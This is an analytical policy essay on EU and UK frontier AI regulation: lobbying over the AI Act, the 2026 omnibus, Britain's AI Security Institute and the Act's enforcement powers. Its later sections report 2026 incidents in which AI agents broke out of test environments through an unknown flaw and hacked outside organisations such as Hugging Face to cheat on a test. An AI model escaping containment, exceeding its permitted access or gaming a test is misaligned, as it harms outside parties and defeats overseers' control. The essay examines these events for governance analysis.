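Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the German government took up the argument. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI.

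On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in an informal negotiating paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted that the EU needed a comprehensive AI law, but argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and that foundation models should come under "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the code would have required developers to publish data sheets with technical information about each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would have drawn up guidelines.

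According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the EU would create penalties only after systematic breaches of the code, and after analysing the failures and assessing the likely impact.

An earlier proposal would have applied the code only to the large providers, most of them American. France, Germany and Italy objected that this would reduce trust in the European providers, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. A government that simply wanted to handicap American companies would have welcomed that proposal. France and Germany preferred light rules for everyone, including OpenAI and Google, because they thought this would be best for their own companies.

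The Parliament was furious, and one of its officials told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German member, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what the Parliament was asking for. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) described a compromise text from the Commission that avoided the term "foundation models" and would make the developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with what the Parliament wanted.

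Negotiators met on 6 December and finished late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. In the first 22 hours they settled the rules for foundation models, agreeing on the two-level system now in the Act, with binding duties above the 10^25 threshold and lighter ones below it. The codes remained only as an aid to compliance.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed, while Corporate Europe Observatory saw a major victory for the industry, because most of the duties the Parliament had wanted for all general-purpose models were gone. Both have a point, since the Parliament kept the principle of binding rules, and the companies got a threshold high enough that, at the time, the strictest duties applied to an American developer but not to the two European ones.

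Macron thought even this went too far. In remarks reported by Brussels Signal (2023), he said Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He also pointed out that British companies would not face the same restrictions, and wanted the EU to review the rules if it lost leading companies because of them.

France and Germany spent the next weeks trying to loosen the rules for the most powerful models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that they did so to protect their national champions. Germany gave way on 30 January 2024, after a coalition party dropped its objections. France, the last holdout, agreed after winning a promise of regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold and protection for business secrets. A threshold that rises over time would help a company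 that expects its models to grow. The member states approved the agreement unanimously on 2 February, and an EU diplomat told Reuters that the aim was to let competitive models develop in Europe.

### What the dispute suggests about governments with a developer

The episode fits the idea that a government resists frontier rules more strongly once it has a developer to protect. The two governments with the most to protect led the opposition, and they kept pressing after the main agreement. Cédric O changed his position after moving from the ministry to the company, though his reasons are hard to know.

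Other explanations are possible. Italy signed the paper although neither company was Italian. The Parliament's proposal was also new in 2023, so the three governments were reacting to a new rule as well as to new companies. They may have sincerely believed that the dangers lay in how people used the models. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, some people in Brussels suspected that Mistral had been serving American interests. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the company had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Their suspicion is not proof, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

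A foreign official could still have learned something from the dispute. French opposition suggested that the French government's fear of catastrophe was at least weaker than its hope of having a national AI company. But the EU passed binding rules even though its three largest member states had tried to stop them, which was some evidence of concern about catastrophe. That evidence would have been stronger if the compromise had not burdened an American company first.

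### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU had another chance to choose between its rules when it adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rules | Who bears most of the direct burden | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Companies that supply or use these systems in Europe, including many European ones | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
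| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Manufacturers, including many European ones | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Mostly foreign developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those model duties | Mostly foreign developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Union's amending law gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the Commission's powers over developers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

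The omnibus even expanded the AI Office's role, giving it exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. The Commission also gained powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, many of which are American. Meanwhile, besides giving European companies extra time, the omnibus extended some relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones and relaxed the duty to train staff in AI. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

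The table appears to be good evidence that the EU keeps safety rules when foreigners pay for them and postpones them when Europeans do, as a sceptic in Washington might conclude, but some details don't fit. The EU gave companies four extra months to add machine-readable marks to text or images generated by AI systems already on the market, and this delay helped large American companies too. The model duties also apply to Mistral, and the EU let them begin on schedule in August 2025, weeks after Mistral's founders signed the call for a pause.

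Foreign companies also have some power in Brussels. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. The frontier rules were in less trouble than this spending would suggest, so they probably did not survive only because the companies that pay for them had no voice.

### Missing standards

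The EU says it delayed the high-risk rules because they were not ready to work. Companies need technical standards that turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps they can follow and check, and these standards were late. The national authorities that have to enforce most of the high-risk rules were late too. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from the European Parliament's research service, and *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reported it to Chinese readers.

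The EU postponed its high-risk rules but kept its frontier rules, which were easier to put into practice. Frontier developers had a Code of Practice from July 2025, and one office in Brussels enforces their duties. A code for a few dozen companies is also much easier to write than standards for every hiring tool and medical device in Europe. A government that cared equally about both sets of rules could therefore have made the same choice.

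The history of the omnibus partly supports this explanation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards were ready. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also describes the delay as giving policymakers time to produce standards and guidance. But the final law sets fixed dates, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. Missing standards also do not explain why the EU extended relief to larger businesses or relaxed the duty to train staff.

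Readiness also depends partly on priorities, since governments more eager to enforce the high-risk rules might have set up their authorities on time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews. The investigation found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

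These shortages affect the frontier rules too. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as its first choice for assessing compliance, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Voss, by now a critic of the Commission's slowness, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, insists that enforcement will continue. The EU kept the frontier rules on schedule, but it has not yet shown how much trouble it will accept to enforce them, including a possible trade dispute with Washington.

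Both explanations predict what happened in 2026, so the pattern gives outsiders little reason to prefer either. The additional relief for European businesses slightly favours the sceptic's explanation. Better evidence may come in late 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the high-risk rules again, the cost to European companies will be the more likely reason. If Mistral came close to the frontier, asked for an exemption from the model duties, and was refused, that would be even better evidence.

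## What does Britain signal without a frontier AI law?

The EU has a binding law on frontier models and about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Because Google DeepMind is American-owned, a British law would burden mostly foreign-owned companies, much as the EU's does. If Britain would sacrifice little by passing such a law, a rival might wonder why a government that says it fears catastrophe has not done so.

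### The bill that never came

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's minister for AI, says that AISI grew out of commitments made at the summit and was the first body of its kind in the world. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

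Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, promised only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. No bill followed, and in September 2026 the Guardian reported that plans for compulsory tests before release had lapsed.

Narayan made the statement on 7 September, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had acted in ways their operators did not intend. One agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it. Narayan announced no frontier AI bill and pointed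 instead to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

That same week the government rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous models, arguing that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A few days later a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In a letter of 23 September to the chair of a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how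 far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### The October measures

On 12 October the minister set out a larger package in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders check developers' claims. They would also consider how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get AI incidents and near misses reported. The bill, which was already before Parliament, is meant to protect essential services.

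Most of this strengthens Britain's own defences, so a government worried only about hackers would want it too. Ministers had good reason to worry about them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, later told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The package did not oblige frontier developers to do anything. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A developer that ignores this advice faces no penalty, and the minister gave up nothing by offering it.

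A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill that could have more force. In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. If an energy company relied on a model, for example, the model's developer might count as one of its critical suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of learning how AI cyber incidents happen and stopping them from happening again. Ministers would still have to consult industry and write secondary legislation.

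The bill was still going through Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported. Even if Smith's broad interpretation is right, a government gives up very little by having a rule-making power it hasn't used. A rival would learn more from the first time a minister ordered an American company to hand over a model.

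### Ten gaps

The fullest account of what Britain lacks is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which a cross-party group of MPs published on 18 November. They identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety:

1. No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. No statutory power to gain access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
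4. Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The EU's AI Act at least partly fills several of these, including the sixth. The MPs recommended measures including targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. They did so while noting that most leading models come from foreign companies "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", so they evidently did not think this made legislation useless.

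### What the institute reveals

In CSET's terms, AISI is mainly a sunk cost. The government cannot recover the £100 million it gave to the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. It also pays more than 100 specialists who could earn far more in industry. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept the institute going, so the concern behind it is not limited to one politician.

These sums are still small for a state. The £115 million for the two newer programmes is less than 0.01% of a year's public spending, and in Quek's experiments a low sunk cost was no more convincing than none. A government that did not fear catastrophe would also have reasons to fund AISI. It would get an early look at foreign models that can find flaws in British computer systems, and AISI has given Britain a standing in AI that its companies alone would not have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade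 Committee adds that testing expertise could become an export industry. A government might well fund AISI whether or not it feared catastrophe, so the institute's existence is weak evidence of sincerity.

Other governments, including China's, can learn from AISI's findings how fast the danger is growing, whatever Britain's reasons for measuring it. In May 2026 AISI published tests of how long a hacking task could be before frontier models stopped finishing it reliably. Since late 2024, that limit had been doubling every five months. Chinese researchers can run similar tests on public models, but they cannot easily check results on unreleased American ones. They may also suspect AISI of publishing selectively, because it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

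AISI's handling of its own incident should slightly reduce that suspicion. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, even though this did some damage to its reputation as an expert in controlling AI agents. An institute that wanted only to make other people's technology look dangerous would have preferred to keep quiet, although it might have feared that the story would come out anyway.

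The institute can also make inaction more embarrassing for the government. On 29 November it warned Burnham in a letter, which the government published the next day, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute called this judgement highly uncertain (AI Security Institute, 2026), but Burnham chose to read the warning aloud to MPs, who can now quote it back to him if the government doesn't act. This ties the government's hands slightly, though less than if Burnham had promised a particular law by a particular date.

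### Testing by consent

AISI depends on developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

In autumn 2026 it became clear that the American government's consent mattered too. The Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. It then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its access after weeks of work with the laboratories and the American government, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

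This arrangement gives Britain a reason not to legislate. A minister who proposes a strict law risks annoying a developer or the White House, and either could end the testing that makes Britain influential. A legal right of access would remove the dependence on goodwill, but only if companies complied. A developer that doesn't need to sell in Britain could refuse, and AISI might end up with less access than it has now.

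The more successful AISI is, the more Britain has to lose by putting the institute's access at risk. This makes AISI an ambiguous sign to a foreign observer. The government may be preserving its one useful tool against catastrophe, or it may enjoy the prestige of testing too much to risk it for safety.

### What the missing law says

In the Bayes example, refusing a popular rule lowered the estimated chance that a government was sincere from 40% to 25%. The drop is much smaller if governments expect the law to be expensive and ineffective. Suppose 80% of sincere governments and 95% of insincere ones would refuse such a law. Of 100 governments, 32 sincere and 57 insincere ones would then refuse, so the estimate would fall only to 36%.

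British ministers seem to think a law would have serious drawbacks. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has acknowledged public demand for action, and a committee with a Labour majority has asked for legislation. If ministers thought such a popular law had few drawbacks, they would probably have passed it. The drawbacks they expect, and whether they are right to expect them, matter more to a rival than the absence of a law.

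A frontier AI law could lose Britain investment. The government wants Britain to develop AI as well as use it, and may fear that American companies would build their offices and data centres elsewhere. But it has been willing to upset technology companies over other harms. In the October speech, Narayan took pride in a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, a planned social media ban for under-16s, and having stood up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk. So a general fear of upsetting investors can't fully explain the lack of a frontier AI law. A sceptic could conclude that British ministers care more about these harms than about catastrophe. A kinder explanation is that a social media ban protects British children whatever other countries do, whereas a ban on training a dangerous model in London would not protect Britain from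 the same model trained in California.

A frontier AI law could plausibly also damage relations with Washington, and the dispute over AISI's access showed that the American government could penalise Britain. Yet Britain tabled its amendment to the cyber bill only eight days after news of the American reversal. If Smith is right about the amendment's reach, a government that was simply afraid of Washington would have waited longer. Choosing a cyber bill and leaving the details for later looks more like an attempt to gain some power over foreign developers without starting a quarrel.

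Ministers give most weight to the risk that British businesses and public services could no longer use frontier models and that AISI could no longer test them. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that a law that caused Britain to lose access to these models would be "counterproductive". Reynolds added that no single country could solve the problem by legislating. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), another report of the interview, quotes Reynolds describing the matter as "not as easy" as passing a law.

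The available figures give this fear only modest support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier law, yet its rate is only four percentage points lower than that of the EU, which has the strictest law in the world. Some of that difference may come from other EU laws, such as those on privacy. But Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a developer could abandon the British market more easily. Missing a few models could also matter a great deal if they were the best at finding security flaws.

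The best explanation for the missing statute seems to be that Britain fears losing access and doubts that its own law would achieve much. This resembles the case of retaliation without reach in the illustrative model, where neither kind of government passes the rule. A rival should therefore not treat the lack of a comprehensive law as strong evidence that Britain is insincere.

The explanation is weaker for the smaller gaps on the committee's list. Britain could protect whistleblowers who work in London for Google DeepMind, or for the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, without requiring anything of a laboratory in California. It could also require companies to report serious incidents that happen in Britain. Developers are unlikely to withdraw their models over such rules. Passing them would show little about the government's sincerity, because an insincere government could pass them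 just as easily, but refusing would be hard to excuse. Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so Britain's reply should come early in 2027.

### The G20 presidency

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, from the United States after a summit in Miami. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had argued in September that governments rather than technology companies should take the biggest decisions on AI, and that he planned to champion global rules during the presidency. On 30 November he gave MPs four principles for talks on these rules, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The first is that humans must be able to control AI at every level and intervene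 when it goes wrong. The second is that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good.

Burnham presented these as the start of a conversation. They do not yet commit anyone to anything, so almost any government could endorse them, even one that planned to ignore them. The prime minister also mentioned talks with leading laboratories, including Anthropic, in which some people had asked for intervention. Developers' support makes an agreement more likely, but it also means that a government gives up less by proposing one.

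The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention that covered the United States and China would overcome the government's main objection to a national law, because it would put nearly all frontier development under common rules. A sincere British government would value that far more than a statute with little effect outside Britain. In the illustrative model, governing 5% of the frontier is worth 0.3 to a sincere government and governing 90% is worth 5.4. Ministers who are honest about why they have no law should be willing to give up much more for a convention than for a national law. An insincere government would like to host the summit but would not have this reason to make concessions for a convention.

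A convention could still turn out like Britain's agreement with Norway on 12 November. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries committed to explore closer work on testing between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, and a dialogue on international rules. The cooperation may be useful, but it depends on available resources, and the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, so either country can withdraw without legal consequences.

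A convention would be a credible signal only if it imposed duties that Britain could break and other countries could see it break. Britain could put incident reporting and independent inspection into its own law without waiting for the United States and China to sign, and apply both to Google DeepMind's London laboratory and to AISI. It could also pay for inspectors from other countries and open British data centres to them. A rival would learn less if Britain offered these measures only after everyone else had agreed, because joining a popular treaty carries little risk of retaliation.

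The most revealing provision would require members to keep a new model out of their markets until independent testers had approved it. British companies might then have to wait for models that competitors in non-member countries were already using. By accepting this provision, the government would risk the loss of access that Reynolds gave as the reason for not passing a law.

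## How does EU law reach developers in the United States and China?

The EU can already order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers do not need EU approval to release a model, but they must meet certain duties by the day of release, and the AI Office can check afterwards whether they did.

The EU's authority over foreign developers comes from its control over access to European customers. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou comes under the AI Act's model rules when it offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Few of those rules clearly apply before then, including while the model is still in the laboratory, where several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

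### What brings a foreign developer under the Act

Article 2 of the AI Act applies the model rules to any provider (roughly, the developer) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The EU regulates foreign cars and toys in much the same way. A model can count as placed on the market even if it is free.

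EU law also applies to a developer that sells only a finished product, such as a chatbot, and keeps the underlying model to itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model is also on the market when its developer builds it into a product and sells that product. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

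Article 51 determines which models count as posing systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to qualify, but its developer can argue that it does not pose such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is comparably capable.

The EU has limited means of checking the developers' figures. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

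### An American model from training to release

If a Californian company planned to train a model with 5 × 10^25 calculations, five times the threshold, and sell it in Europe, its duties would take effect roughly as follows.

| When | What the company does | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| January | Plans the training run | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
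| February to May | Trains and tests the model in California | Little that clearly applies yet, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before release |
| June | Releases the model in the United States only | No new duties |
| August | Prepares the European release | A written mandate for a representative in the EU |
| 1 September | Releases the model in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy, safety evaluations, risk reduction and cybersecurity |
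| From then on | Sells and updates the model | Reports of serious incidents, up-to-date documents and cooperation with the AI Office |

The January notice comes from Article 52 and is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for testing. The article's wording suggests that the company should tell the Commission about a model that does not exist yet, although most of the Act will not apply to that model for another eight months. A company with no plans to sell in Europe would have no reason to send the notice.

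By September, the company must have technical documentation, a summary of its training data, and a policy for complying with EU copyright law under Article 53. It must also give other businesses the information they need to build on the model.

The representative required by Article 54 gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU. The representative, who can be a person or a firm, checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who believes that the company is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why.

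Article 55 sets out the safety duties. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The company must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Doing all this for the first time in late August would be hard, so in practice the September deadline affects what the company does and records in the spring.

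### From a letter to a market ban

Suppose in November a European energy company complains that criminals have used the model to break into its network. The AI Office can invite the developer to a structured dialogue, or use Article 91 to request documents and other information. Refusing such a request is grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer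 to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous twelve months. That could rule out some of the best candidates, since developers often hire the people who are good at testing their models.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

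Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. If the Californian company had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must first show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each information request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years in total.

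A foreign observer would learn more about the Commission's motives from a ban than from a fine, because a ban would also take the model away from European businesses.

### A Chinese model with downloadable weights

A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights comes under the same law if it makes the model available to Europeans as part of its business. Most of the duties do not apply if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold and has a genuine open-source licence. The table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that the developer of such a model does not need to supply the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The developer does not need a European representative either. Above the threshold, the exemptions end and the laboratory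 has the same duties as the Californian company.

Because the model's weights are open, the AI Office's staff can download and test it without asking anyone in China. They would still need the laboratory's help to learn how it trained the model and how much computing it used.

Making the laboratory obey an order would be much harder. If it earns little in Europe and has no assets there, it can ignore a fine, and the EU would need help from Chinese authorities to collect it. The Commission could order the laboratory to stop offering the model to Europeans, and could pressure companies that host it or sell services built on it, but nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. Losing the European market also matters less to a developer that gives its model away, unless it hopes to sell other services there.

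No enforcement action against a named Chinese developer appears to be public, though Chinese companies may have received some of the AI Office's first requests for information.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model developers in the EU, so this is close to a first-hand account. The office had been very cooperative until then, but now it expected developers to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties.

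The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

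The AI Office has few staff to handle this correspondence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit responsible for evaluating models at 36 people, and other reports put it at about 40. Either figure is little more than one person for each company that received a request. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These may help it find problems that it does not have the staff to look for.

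The Commission's language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 14 October Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where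 they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the EU used the mildest of its powers and threatened to use stronger ones. Sending a letter carries very little risk for the Commission, but opening a case against two of America's leading AI companies could carry more, and the Commission may lose because it is not certain that the AI Act covers what happened.

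### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Two of the models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test.

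OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its internal controls, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and by October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

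Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Article 2(8) makes this difficult because it excludes from the Act any research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. The EU included this exclusion to avoid holding back research, and presumably did not anticipate research that could cause such a breach.

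Commission officials argue that the exclusion stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Article 2(8) contains no such condition, though it would be a sensible one. The article does say that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had been trying to keep its agents inside.

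Stanciuc reports another theory from people familiar with the Commission's plans: the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, among others. A defence lawyer would reply that the duty applies to providers of models on the market, so it begins only at release.

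The release dates could matter more than either theory. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI was not testing a model "prior to" its release, and the exclusion should not apply. OpenAI might also have had a duty to report the incident to the AI Office without undue delay, in which case Benifei had good reason to complain. OpenAI could answer that the version it was testing was a different model from the one it was selling. The Commission's case looks much weaker for one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents, which was internal and unreleased. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

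Other laws apply even when the AI Act does not. Article 2(8) requires developers to follow other EU law during research and testing, so a court could still hold a company responsible for damage to a European business. But courts usually act after the harm, whereas the AI Act's safety duties are meant to prevent it.

This gap makes the law less valuable to a government that fears catastrophe. In the illustrative model, which uses invented numbers, a rule that governed 90% of the frontier gave a sincere government a net gain of 4, even when other countries retaliated. If half of the danger comes from models that nobody has released yet, the rule effectively governs only 45%, and the net gain falls to 1.3. A sincere government would abandon the rule if it governed less than about 23%. The gap would matter little to an insincere government, because it can still fine companies for what they sell.

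If the Commission tries to extend the Act to laboratories in California, that would be some evidence that it is sincere about safety, because a sincere regulator has a particular reason to want the Act to apply there. The evidence would be weak if the Commission only wanted to collect a fine, and stronger if it insisted on changes to how the companies test their models.

### EU safety teams inside the laboratories

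Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). An official working in the same building as the researchers might have noticed before the Hugging Face breach that the test environment was not secure, and might have heard about the breach before OpenAI published its account.

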